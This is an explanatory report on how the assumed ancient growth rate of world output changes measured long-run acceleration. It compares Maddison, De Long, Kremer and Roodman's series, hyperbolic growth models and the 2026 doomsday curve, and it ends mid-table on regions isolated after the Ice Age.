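# How the assumed ancient growth rate affects estimates of long-run acceleration in world output

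## World product, growth rates and doubling times

World product (often called gross world product, or GWP) is the total value of the goods and services that people produce worldwide in a year, adjusted for inflation. It grew by about 2.8% a year over the twentieth century. Growth was far slower in antiquity, but nobody measured it then, and estimates of how much it has sped up differ severalfold. A common figure for the years 1 to 1700 is 0.1% a year, which makes twentieth-century growth 28 times as fast. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1000 imply less than 0.02% a year, which makes twentieth-century growth about 180 times as fast.

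Both ratios are calculated correctly, but they use different ancient baselines. An ancient baseline is the average yearly growth rate of world product over a stated period before industrialization, and an acceleration ratio is a later growth rate divided by an earlier one. Because the baseline is a very small denominator, changing it by a few hundredths of a percentage point can change the ratio severalfold.

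The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025) described a belief in Silicon Valley that AI able to outperform most people at most desk jobs will lift growth to 20–30% a year or more. Believers point out that for most of history the idea of any economic growth would have sounded just as preposterous.

### The usual sequence of growth rates

A growth rate is the percentage by which world product rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years world product takes to double. For small rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent, where the 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). The Economist's article gives a sequence of growth rates that often appears in discussions of long-run growth, and the doubling times below are calculated from those rates.

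| Period | Growth of world product per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1700 | 0.1% | about 690 years |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5% | about 140 years |
| End of the nineteenth century | 1.9% | about 37 years |
| Twentieth century | 2.8% | about 25 years |

Growth has stayed near the top of that range. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, world product would double in about 23 years.

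In the first row, growth of 0.1% a year gives a doubling time of 690 years, but the article puts the doubling time before 1700 at nearly a millennium. Rounding probably explains the difference. In the summary of the OECD's *The World Economy*, which sets out Maddison's estimates, world population grew by only a sixth in the first millennium and income per person did not rise. Between 1000 and 1820, population grew fourfold and income per person by about 50%, so output grew about sixfold. Output therefore rose about sevenfold from year 1 to 1820. If it grew 0.5% a year after 1700, it grew about 0.08% a year over the seventeen centuries before, which gives a doubling time of some 870 years. Rounding 0.08% up to 0.1% lowers the twentieth century's acceleration ratio from about 35 to 28.

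The article also describes the world economy before 1700 as stagnant, but on Maddison's figures output nearly quadrupled between AD 1 and 1700, with almost all of the increase coming after 1000. Growth averaged about 0.015% a year in the first millennium and about 0.17% from 1000 to 1700, eleven times as much. A single average for the whole period hides that difference, so an ancient baseline growth rate is hard to interpret without the dates it covers.

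Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* covers the year 1 to 2025 in international dollars, a hypothetical currency that buys the same quantity and quality of goods in any country and any year. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards. It extends these back to 1820 using growth rates from the Maddison Project Database, and from 1820 back to the year 1 using growth rates from Maddison's own final database. The ancient levels in the series are therefore derived from Maddison's estimates of ancient growth and can't serve as an independent check on them.

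### Why output could grow while incomes barely moved

World product equals population times income per person, so its growth rate is very nearly the sum of their growth rates. Maddison's estimates imply that output grew about 0.22% a year from 1000 to 1820, with population growth contributing 0.17 percentage points and growth in income per person contributing 0.05. In *The World Economy* (2003), Maddison called growth before 1820 "largely extensive", meaning that output grew mostly because population did.

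The usual explanation is that the world was a Malthusian economy, in which population grows to absorb any extra output, so income per person stays near subsistence. It is named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in the eighteenth century that population would outrun harvests. Suppose a farming village has a fixed amount of land, and its harvest rises with the square root of the number of people who work it. A better plough raises the harvest by 10%. At first everyone eats 10% more, and more children survive. But each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so income per person falls, returning to its old level once the population has grown by 21%. The total harvest is then also 21% larger, so the plough has raised population and output but not income per person.

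English wages fit this account. The Economist's article cites the economic historian Greg Clark's finding that a construction worker in 1800 earned the same real wage as one in 1230. But in *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*, Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) assembled annual figures for income per person in six European countries over seven hundred years. They confirmed that sustained growth is recent, but rejected the claim that living standards did not grow over the long run before the Industrial Revolution. "Malthusian" is best read as a description of the world average over long periods, and even that average rose slowly after 1000.

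Confusing growth in income per person with growth in total output can badly distort a comparison. The Bank of England's *How has growth changed over time?* gives growth of 0.01% a year for the nearly three thousand years before 1750 and 1.5% since. These are rates for income per person, from estimates by the economist Bradford De Long, but the page then applies them to the size of the economy, which it says doubled every 6,000 years before 1750 and every 50 years afterwards. De Long's population figures, in an account hosted by Equitable Growth, rise from 50 million in 1000 BCE to 720 million in 1750, so world product must have doubled about every 650 years, even if incomes hardly changed. That is growth of about 0.1% a year, close to the common figure for 1 to 1700, although the two sets of estimates disagree about particular centuries. In the first millennium, for example, population grows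 by more than half in De Long's figures but by only a sixth in Maddison's.

### An equation for growth that depends on size

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), started from a world product of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. That is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars. By 2019 the figure was about $74 trillion. The rise amounts to between fifteen and sixteen doublings in twelve thousand years, and the latest took only the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019. A constant growth rate cannot produce such a history. One simple way to describe it is to let the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

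growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world product (or population, in some studies), s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the scale exponent. The growth rate is proportional to y raised to the power B. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever world product doubles. If B is 0.55, each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the study, gives 0.55 as its preferred estimate, based on fitting a version of the equation with random shocks to the data since 10,000 BCE.

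The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied the equation to world population in 1960, and their reasoning helps explain what B represents. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, their combined population also grows at 1%, so constant growth requires no contact between them. When people copy one another's inventions, a larger population has more inventions to copy, and its growth rate can rise with its size. Crowding and competition for resources tend to slow growth as population rises, and B summarizes the net effect.

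When B is 0, y^B equals 1 and the growth rate is simply s. This is exponential growth: every doubling takes equally long, and y is finite at every future date however long the process runs. When B is above 0 the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the starting level and t the number of years since the start. The quantity in the main bracket begins positive and falls by the same amount each year, so it must reach zero. Since y is that quantity raised to a negative power, y becomes infinite at the same moment. The wait until then is y₀^(−B) divided by sB, which simplifies to 1 divided by (B × the starting growth rate). Any B above zero gives a finite answer, and a small B only postpones the date. The research group AI Impacts estimated values of B equivalent to 0.5 to 0.75 from De Long's data. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an economy on this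 path that is growing at 1% a year is about 200 years from infinity, which is what the formula gives for B = 0.5. For B = 0.75 the wait is 133 years.

Counting doublings gives the same result without calculus. Under the equation, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, a factor of one half with B = 1 and about 0.68 with B = 0.55. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next two take 50 and 25 years with B = 1, and about 68 and 47 years with B = 0.55.

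| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| Second | 100 years | 68 years | 50 years |
| Third | 100 years | 47 years | 25 years |
| Fourth | 100 years | 32 years | 12.5 years |
| All doublings, without end | never completed | about 315 years | 200 years |

With B = 1, the doubling times of 100, 50, 25 years and so on add up to 200 years, twice the first doubling time. With B = 0.55, they add up to about 3.2 times the first doubling time. "Reaching infinity" here means only that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite stretch of time.

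This report uses "hyperbolic growth" for any case with B above 0, and "strict" hyperbolic growth for B = 1.

The economist Michael Kremer studied a million years of population estimates and found that, until 1950, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population.

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its own logarithm. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in the equation above each doubling multiplies it by a fixed factor. Doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at any given time. Evidence that growth has sped up is therefore not enough to establish a finite-time infinity, because that depends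 on how quickly the doubling times shrink.

No real economy can become infinite, and von Foerster's group seems to have meant its own projection as a joke. It projected that world population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) proposes the human lifespan as a natural limit, with growth leaving the hyperbolic path once the time left before the projected infinity is down to about one lifespan. For Roodman, the infinity may still indicate where the system is heading. Output could rise enormously without becoming infinite, or the system could collapse if growth undermines something it needs, such as natural resources.

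### Three readings of the record

Economists interpret the long record in three main ways, and they disagree most about the centuries before 1700, where the figures are weakest. Kremer and Roodman model it as one accelerating trend, with B above zero throughout and the agricultural and industrial revolutions as departures from that trend. Robin Hanson divides it into growth modes, such as farming and industry, which are long periods of exponential growth at a roughly constant rate, each faster than the last. A third group treats the Industrial Revolution as a one-off change in how growth works, not a continuation of an older accelerating trend.

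## How the assumed ancient rate changes the measured acceleration

Three common measures of how much growth has sped up are the acceleration ratio, the gap between two growth rates in percentage points, and the scale exponent B. Changing the assumed ancient rate changes the ratio a great deal, B moderately, and the gap hardly at all. The table compares twentieth-century growth of 2.8% a year with four ancient baselines. Its last column assumes output grew a thousandfold between the ancient and modern dates, which is close to the 939-fold rise from 1 CE to 2019 in Roodman's series.

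| Ancient baseline | Doubling time | Acceleration ratio | Gap in percentage points | Two-point estimate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 460 years | 19 | 2.65 | 0.42 |
| 0.10% | 690 years | 28 | 2.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.05% | 1,390 years | 56 | 2.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.02% | 3,470 years | 140 | 2.78 | 0.72 |

Any ancient growth rate between 0.05% and 0.15% rounds to 0.1%. Even if the historical estimates are accurate, rounding therefore allows a ratio of modern to ancient growth anywhere from about 19 to 56.

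The modern growth rate adds much less uncertainty. Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), and in the July update reported by the Australian Industry Group (2026), range from 3.0% to 3.4%. Dividing these by a baseline of 0.1% gives ratios of 30 to 34. The treatment of new kinds of goods matters more. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income per person since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. A factor of four over two centuries adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, and it lifts twentieth-century growth in his series from 2.9% to 3.6%. This adjustment raises the ratio by only about a quarter, whereas halving the baseline doubles it.

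The gap between the ancient and modern growth rates barely depends on the assumed ancient rate, because the ancient rate is tiny next to the modern one. For the same reason, the gap shows very little about changes among slow growth rates. A rise from 0.02% to 0.1% a year is a fivefold acceleration that cuts the doubling time from about 3,500 years to 700, but the difference is only 0.08 percentage points. The gap reliably shows how much faster output grows now, but it helps little in determining whether growth was already speeding up before industrialization, the question on which the three readings of the record disagree.

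The two-point estimate of B comes straight from the growth equation. If the growth rate was g₁ when output was Y₁, and g₂ when output was Y₂, then g₁ = s × Y₁^B and g₂ = s × Y₂^B. Dividing one equation by the other removes s, and taking logarithms gives

B = ln(g₂/g₁) / ln(Y₂/Y₁)

Halving g₁ adds ln(2), or 0.69, to the numerator. If output grew a thousandfold, the denominator is 6.9, so B rises by 0.10. This modest change still affects projections. The formula for the time left before output becomes infinite gives about 84 years for an economy growing at 2.8% a year if B is 0.42, and about 50 years if B is 0.72.

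B is more sensitive to the assumed ancient growth rate when the two output levels are closer together. An average growth rate over a long window should be paired with an output level near the middle of that window, not the level at its start. In De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods, the midpoint (the geometric mean of the first and last values) is about $160 billion for 1 to 1700 and $8,900 billion for the twentieth century, a 56-fold difference. With these levels, halving the ancient rate adds 0.17 to B. B itself is about 0.84, compared with 0.48 in the table for nearly the same pair of growth rates. The choice of levels can therefore affect B more than a twofold error in the ancient rate.

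### The dates of the baseline

The ratio also depends on which centuries the baseline covers. The next table shows 2.8% divided by the growth rates in Roodman's series and in two of De Long's. De Long infers ancient income per person from population growth in his preferred series and holds it constant before 1500 in his alternative.

| Period of the baseline | Roodman | De Long, preferred | De Long, constant income |
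|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 72 | 72 | 75 |
| 1 to 1000 | 66 | 43 | 63 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 17 | 28 | 30 |
| 1 to 1700 | 29 | 28 | 28 |

Within Roodman's series, the ratio ranges from 17 to 72 depending only on the dates. The three series nearly agree for the years 1 to 1700, which may explain why 0.1% became the usual figure. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the series share most of their ancient population figures. De Long took his from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and both Kremer and Roodman relied on the same historical atlas for most of the period. De Long warned that long-run population estimates can agree and still be wrong.

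The ratio of about 180 for Maddison's first millennium is based on the small population rise in the OECD summary. Roodman's table combines Maddison's income figures for that period with a population rise of nearly 60%, which raises the baseline growth rate to 0.043% a year and cuts the ratio to 66.

### How an error in one level changes two growth rates

Researchers calculate an ancient growth rate from estimated levels at two dates:

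average growth rate = ln(Y_end / Y_start) / T

where T is the number of years between the dates. Now suppose the true level at the end was k times the estimate. The corrected rate is ln(k × Y_end / Y_start) / T, which is the old rate plus ln(k)/T.

The same level is also the starting point of the next period, so correcting it lowers that period's growth rate by ln(k) divided by the period's length. If historians have underestimated population in 1 CE, for instance, growth was faster before that date than they thought and slower afterwards. The error in the growth rate is larger for the shorter period. If the estimates at both ends of a period are wrong by the same factor, the errors cancel, so only the error in one level relative to the other affects the growth rate.

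An error in estimated ancient output can greatly change the acceleration ratio when the baseline period is short and growth is slow. In Roodman's figures, world product was $78.4 billion in 1 CE and $120 billion in 1000, which implies growth of 0.043% a year. If output in 1 CE was 50% higher and the figure for 1000 is right, growth falls by 0.041 percentage points to about 0.002% a year, and the acceleration ratio rises from 66 to about 1,400. With a baseline from 1 to 1700, the same correction raises the ratio only from 29 to 39, because it is spread over 1,700 years.

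Such an error can make an acceleration in world population growth look like a deceleration. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Population grew about 0.037% a year before 1 CE and 0.061% a year from then to 1500, a 1.6-fold acceleration. Roodman's slightly different figures of 4, 168 and 438 million give a 1.7-fold acceleration.

Raising the 1 CE figure by half, to 255 million, increases the growth rate before 1 CE by ln(1.5)/10,000, or 0.004 percentage points, to 0.042% a year. It reduces the later rate by ln(1.5)/1,500, or 0.027 points, to 0.034%, so measured growth slows down after 1 CE.

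The higher figure, 255 million, is the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben's estimate for 1 CE. It appears in a U.S. Census Bureau compilation, where the published estimates for that date run from 170 to 400 million. Kremer's number is at the bottom of that range. The table below changes only the population in 1 CE and keeps Kremer's figures for the other two dates.

| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year before | Growth per year after, to 1500 | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
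|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 |
| 200 million | 0.039% | 0.050% | 1.3 |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% | 0.5 |
| 400 million | 0.046% | 0.004% | 0.1 |

The two rates are equal if world population in 1 CE was about 231 million, only 36% above Kremer's figure. HYDE, a historical database whose error margins Roodman used to weight his data, gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for that year.

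Changing only the 1 CE population exaggerates the slowdown somewhat, since a source with a high figure for 1 CE may also have a high one for 1500. Biraben's estimate for 1500 is 460 million, and with his figures for both years, growth after 1 CE was only about 5% slower than before. The result also depends on the starting population. Published estimates for 10,000 BCE range from 1 to 10 million. Starting from 10 million, with 255 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, growth accelerates very slightly instead of slowing.

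The scale exponent, B, changes sign along with the acceleration. Calculated from the midpoint levels of the two periods, B for population before 1500 is about 0.21 with Kremer's original figures and about −0.08 with 255 million people in 1 CE. B calculated between ancient and industrial times stays well above zero with either figure, because modern growth is so much faster. The 1 CE estimate therefore matters little when measuring the total acceleration since antiquity, but it can determine whether growth appears to have accelerated before 1500.

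### Running growth backwards

One way to reduce the problem is to ask what a growth rate would imply over a much longer period. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued this in a discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel had found little evidence of a long accelerating trend before industrialization. Christiano was more sympathetic to continuous acceleration, but agreed that a 1.5-fold error in the 1 CE population could eliminate the apparent speed-up after that date. He thought the real error could easily be larger.

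Suppose output grew fivefold from 1 to 1700 and had been growing at the same rate since 10,000 BCE. The earlier period is 10,000/1,700, or about 5.9, times as long, so output would have grown by a factor of 5^5.9, or about 13,000, before 1 CE. If income per person barely changed, population would have grown by about the same factor. Dividing the 170 million people alive in 1 CE by 13,000 gives a world population of only 13,000 in 10,000 BCE, while the lowest estimate in the Census Bureau's compilation is 1 million. Christiano argued that the uncertainty about early growth is far too small to explain that difference.

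Assuming less growth from 1 to 1500 changes the result dramatically, because the calculation raises that growth factor to a high power. Christiano pointed out that if growth over that period was only twofold, as it might have been if the estimate for 1 CE is wrong, the same method implies about 100-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is plausible, since Kremer's figures imply about 43-fold population growth over those years.

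The table shows the results of applying Christiano's method to his two examples and to three sets of population estimates. To make the rows comparable, each calculation runs backwards from 170 million people in 1 CE.

| Growth assumed | Implied growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Implied population in 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold, 1 to 1700 (Christiano's first example) | 13,000-fold | 13,000 |
| 3.6-fold, 1 to 1700 (Kremer) | 1,800-fold | 93,000 |
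| 2.5-fold, 1 to 1500 (Kremer) | 450-fold | 380,000 |
| Twofold, 1 to 1500 (Christiano's second example) | 100-fold | 1.7 million |
| One-sixth, 1 to 1000 (Maddison) | 4.7-fold | 36 million |

The first two rows imply far fewer people in 10,000 BCE than even the lowest published estimate. On those figures, average growth must have been faster from 1 to 1700 than over the previous ten millennia. But this result also depends on the population assumed for 1 CE. With 255 million people in that year, Kremer's growth to 1700 is only 2.4-fold, which implies about 1.5 million people in 10,000 BCE. That is within the published range, so the average rate need not have changed. The same assumption reduces the growth in Christiano's example from fivefold to 3.3-fold, which still implies only about 210,000 people in 10,000 BCE, so average growth must still have been faster after 1 CE.

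Neither row shows when growth sped up, or whether it did so gradually. The period from 1 to 1700 includes the two centuries after 1500, when population grew about 0.18% a year in Kremer's table, three times the average for the previous fifteen centuries. A sudden change around 1500 would raise the average for the whole period just as a gradual acceleration would. Christiano accepted that two revolutions, agricultural and industrial, could still explain history, but only if the second started by about 1500, much earlier than the usual date for the Industrial Revolution.

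In the last row, by contrast, projecting the growth rate of Maddison's first millennium back to 10,000 BCE gives 36 million people, over three times the highest estimate in the compilation. Average growth before 1 CE must therefore have been faster than in the thousand years after it. With Kremer's figures for the same thousand years, the method gives about 2 million people, which is within the published range and so consistent with no change in growth. Back-projection can rule out a constant rate that is far too high or too low, but it cannot distinguish between rates that differ by a factor of 1.6 when estimates of the starting population differ by a factor of ten.

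Garfinkel also objected that, even with perfect data, a fast stretch need not mark a lasting change, because growth varies by chance from one period to the next. Garfinkel preferred to fit a model that allows for exponential or hyperbolic growth, plus random variation, and use the data to test whether to reject the exponential version. Christiano thought fitting yearly growth rates would add assumptions and make the result more sensitive to noise. He preferred to compare widely spaced points and check whether growth had sped up after a few doublings.

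The ancient record is short when measured in doublings. In Kremer's table, population doubled 5.4 times in the ten thousand years before 1 CE and 1.3 times from then until 1500. A single epidemic or a run of good harvests could account for much of the difference in growth rates between the two periods.

### Why income per person is a worse baseline

Ancient growth in income per person, which excludes population growth, is so close to zero that small revisions to the estimates can change its sign.

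Maddison's later estimates, which Roodman reproduces, put world income per person at $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Income per person fell by about 0.003% a year in the first millennium. In Roodman's series, which adds newer data for recent years, it grew 1.73% a year from 1913 to 2019. Dividing the modern rate by the ancient one gives roughly −570, which is not a useful measure of acceleration.

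Small changes in the assumed ancient income greatly change the ratio. If average income in 1 CE was $450, a reduction of less than 4%, growth in the first millennium becomes very slightly positive and the ratio is about 2,600. At $453, growth is exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. No one knows ancient incomes to within a few dollars, so the data are too imprecise to show which result is right.

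A longer period gives a positive rate in most series, but the ratio still depends heavily on the method.

| Income series | 1 to 1000 | 1000 to 1500 | 1 to 1500 | 1.73% divided by the 1–1500 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | −0.003% | 0.045% | 0.013% | 135 |
| Roodman | −0.003% | 0.064% | 0.019% | 89 |
| De Long, inferred from population growth | 0.020% | 0.007% | 0.016% | 110 |
| De Long, constant before 1500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |

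Roodman's ratio is lower than Maddison's mainly because he used newer estimates for Western Europe, which raise average world income in 1500 to $625. De Long's inferred series reverses Maddison's pattern, with most of the growth before 1000 and little after. His constant-income series shows zero growth because he had no measurements and assumed income stayed near subsistence. An "infinite" acceleration calculated from that series would therefore be a result of his assumption.

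The two-point estimate of B fails in the same way, because a zero or negative growth rate has no usable logarithm. The gap in percentage points can still be calculated, and it is about 1.7 in every row of the table.

Technology can also improve while incomes stay flat. In Kremer's simplest model, which is Malthusian, the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of population multiplied by land's share of output. Kremer generously estimated that share at one-third. Population growth of 0.061% a year from 1 to 1500 would therefore imply that technology grew about 0.02% a year, even with no growth in income. Measuring ancient technological progress by income per person would misleadingly give a rate of zero.

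### What long averages hide

The average growth rate over a period depends only on the levels at the start and end, so it is the same whether growth was steady or went through booms and collapses. A population that doubled over two centuries and then lost half its people to disease would have an average growth rate of zero over the whole period.

Kremer's table contains several such swings. Population grew about 0.19% a year in the eleventh century and 0.12% in the twelfth. It did not grow in the thirteenth, which Kremer links to the Mongol invasions, and it fell by 0.03% a year in the fourteenth, the century of the Black Death. In the fifteenth it grew 0.19% a year. The average for the five centuries is 0.09%. A baseline for 1000 to 1200 would be 0.15%, and one for 1200 to 1400 would be slightly negative, although both come from the same table and each covers two centuries.

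Growth before 1 CE looks equally uneven. Population grew only about 0.03% a year from 10,000 to 1000 BCE, then 0.12% a year over the next thousand years, twice the average rate for 1 to 1500. The same population estimates therefore show a 1.6-fold acceleration when the fifteen centuries after 1 CE are compared with the ten millennia before, but show growth slowing by half when they are compared with only the previous millennium.

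The spacing of the estimates makes early growth look smoother than later growth. Kremer's table has no figure between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, but from 1000 CE onwards it has one at least every hundred years. The table therefore doesn't show a boom and collapse that happened entirely within that early gap, while a similar episode in the Middle Ages appears as two or three separate growth rates.

The length of the period also affects comparisons with the present. In the population figures De Long used, world population grew about 1.35% a year over the twentieth century, or 22 times the average for 1 to 1500. But booms and collapses have less time to cancel out over one century than over fifteen. The twentieth-century rate is only about 7 times that of the fastest single century before 1500. That century was the fifteenth, when population was recovering from the Black Death, but the eleventh grew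 almost as fast without a comparable collapse just before it. The medieval growth did not last, and by 1400 the world had slightly fewer people than in 1200.

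## The case for one accelerating trend

On this view, the growth rate has risen with the size of the human economy for at least twelve thousand years, and the booms and collapses of single centuries are noise around that trend. The case rests on curves that fit the long record and on an economic explanation of why a larger economy should grow faster.

### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

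In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted world population to the curve

population = 179 billion / (years left until the final date)^0.99

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the original doomsday calculation used 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. In the best fit, population becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The fitted exponent of 0.99 equals 1/B, where the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power B. B was therefore about 1.01, almost exactly strict hyperbolic growth. On such a curve, population doubles each time the number of years left before the final date halves.

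The precise day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Roodman suspects that the three chose the date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it, since fixing the date reduces the problem to fitting a straight line to logarithms.

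For three decades population ran slightly ahead of the curve. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 paper in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the final date. The curve then rose sharply and population fell behind. United Nations projections put world population at about 8.3 billion in 2026, a level the curve passed in 2004. By November 2025, with one year left, the curve had reached 179 billion.

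According to Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), von Foerster never expected the curve to hold until the end. He thought society would develop some control mechanism, like a thermostat, to keep population within bounds.

The curve also fits ancient population poorly. It gives only 95 million people in 1 CE, little more than half of Kremer's 170 million, and Kremer's figure is already at the bottom of the published range. Population on the curve therefore grows about 0.11% a year from 1 to 1700, compared with 0.075% in Kremer's table. The three authors reported a typical error of only 7% against their own data, but their curve's growth rate over this period is some 40% higher than Kremer's.

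If B is exactly 1, then 1 divided by population falls in a straight line over time. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, plotted this reciprocal back to 10,000 BCE and found three straight stretches: 10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE, and 1400 to 1950. Nielsen concluded that growth was hyperbolic for 89% of the time and that the Industrial Revolution did not boost population. But the lines have different slopes. For a given population, growth was about 6.5 times as fast before 500 BCE as after 500 CE, and the fitted rate fell from 0.25% a year in 500 BCE to 0.06% in 500 CE. Nielsen's result therefore supports hyperbolic growth within each stretch but counts against using one equation for all three.

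### Why growth might rise with population

Kremer used a model with only three assumptions to explain why growth would depend on size, which a curve's fit to the data cannot explain by itself.

The first concerns production. Land is fixed, so output rises less than proportionally with the number of workers. If land's share of output is one-third, then

output = A × p^(2/3)

where A is the level of technology and p is population. Dividing by p gives income per person, A / p^(1/3).

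The second assumption is that the economy is Malthusian, so income per person stays at subsistence. p^(1/3) must therefore rise exactly as fast as A, which means population grows three times as fast as technology.

The third assumption is about ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. One farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another farmer from using it, so an invention can benefit everyone. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of potential inventors:

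growth rate of A = r × p

where r measures how inventive each person is. Combining the three assumptions gives

growth rate of p = 3r × p

This is the growth equation with B = 1. Twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast, which lets the population grow twice as fast. Since income per person is constant, world product grows at the same rate as population.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods starting a million years ago. His simplest regression has an intercept close to zero and a slope of 0.524, so each additional billion people adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. The table compares growth calculated from that slope with growth in his data.

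| Start of period | Population | Growth per year from the slope | Growth per year in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.0045% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1300 | 360 million | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.32% | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

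A model with one slope fits the data well across a thousandfold range of population. The regression explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, though modern data account for much of that, because no period before 1700 had growth above 0.25% a year. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%, but the slope barely changed.

Kremer also argued that random errors in the population estimates work against his result. If historians underestimate population in some year, measured growth after that year is too high, so a low population appears to cause fast growth, the opposite of what his model predicts. The argument covers only independent errors, and Kremer acknowledged that a bias shared by those who compiled the figures would be more serious.

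His best evidence that the trend predates industry is the comparison over the longest period. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, and about fifty times as fast over the next ten thousand years. No plausible revision of the figure for 1 CE could remove a gap that large. But farming began near the boundary between the two periods, so a single jump in the growth rate would explain the gap as well as an accelerating trend would.

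### How much the result depends on the assumptions about ideas

Kremer estimated the exponent, B, from the data and got 1.03 (standard error 0.08) using figures up to 1980 and 1.22 (standard error 0.11) using figures up to 1960. Without the weights, the estimates were 1.43 and 0.91, respectively. He advised treating all four with caution because quite different values of B fit the data almost equally well.

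Theory doesn't require B to be exactly 1 either. The simple model assumes that each inventor improves technology by a fixed percentage, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version, with a parameter φ for the effect of existing technology on new discoveries. At φ = 1 the simple model holds. At φ = 0 each invention adds a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology advances, and below zero even the amounts shrink. In a Malthusian economy this gives

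B = 1 − L × (1 − φ)

where L is land's share of output. With L at one-third and φ = 0, B is 0.67, so growth still accelerates although each idea matters proportionally less.

Acceleration can disappear if ideas become hard enough to find. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* warned that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on American data for 1930 to 2015, that corresponds to a φ of about −2.1. With land's share at one-third, the formula then gives a B of −0.03, which makes growth slightly slower than exponential. But Kremer regarded one-third as a generous figure for land, and with a share of one-tenth, B is 0.69. It is also unclear why an estimate from modern American data should apply to Neolithic farmers.

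Kremer could more firmly rule out the rival explanation that technological progress accelerates because of existing technology alone, with population playing no part. To reproduce the historical trend, φ would have to be about 4, and a doubling of technology would then make it improve eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but no such acceleration occurred.

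The fuller version of the model also predicts that population growth will slow. People can have only so many children, so technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and incomes rise. At high incomes, people choose smaller families. Kremer published this prediction in 1993, so a world of 8.3 billion growing at less than 1% a year does not refute the model, although his simple slope would imply growth of more than 4%.

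Under the fuller model, someone could also accept Kremer's whole account of the past and still expect no further acceleration. Kremer found parameter values that give B = 1 under Malthusian conditions but steady technological growth of 2% a year once population grows at a constant 1%. In this case, φ is 0.4 and research output rises slightly faster than the number of researchers.

### Regions cut off from one another

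Population and technology rose together in the world as a whole, so it is hard to tell from world totals which caused which. Kremer therefore compared regions that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. The five regions then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more people and so more inventors, and should have been further ahead when contact resumed.

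| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
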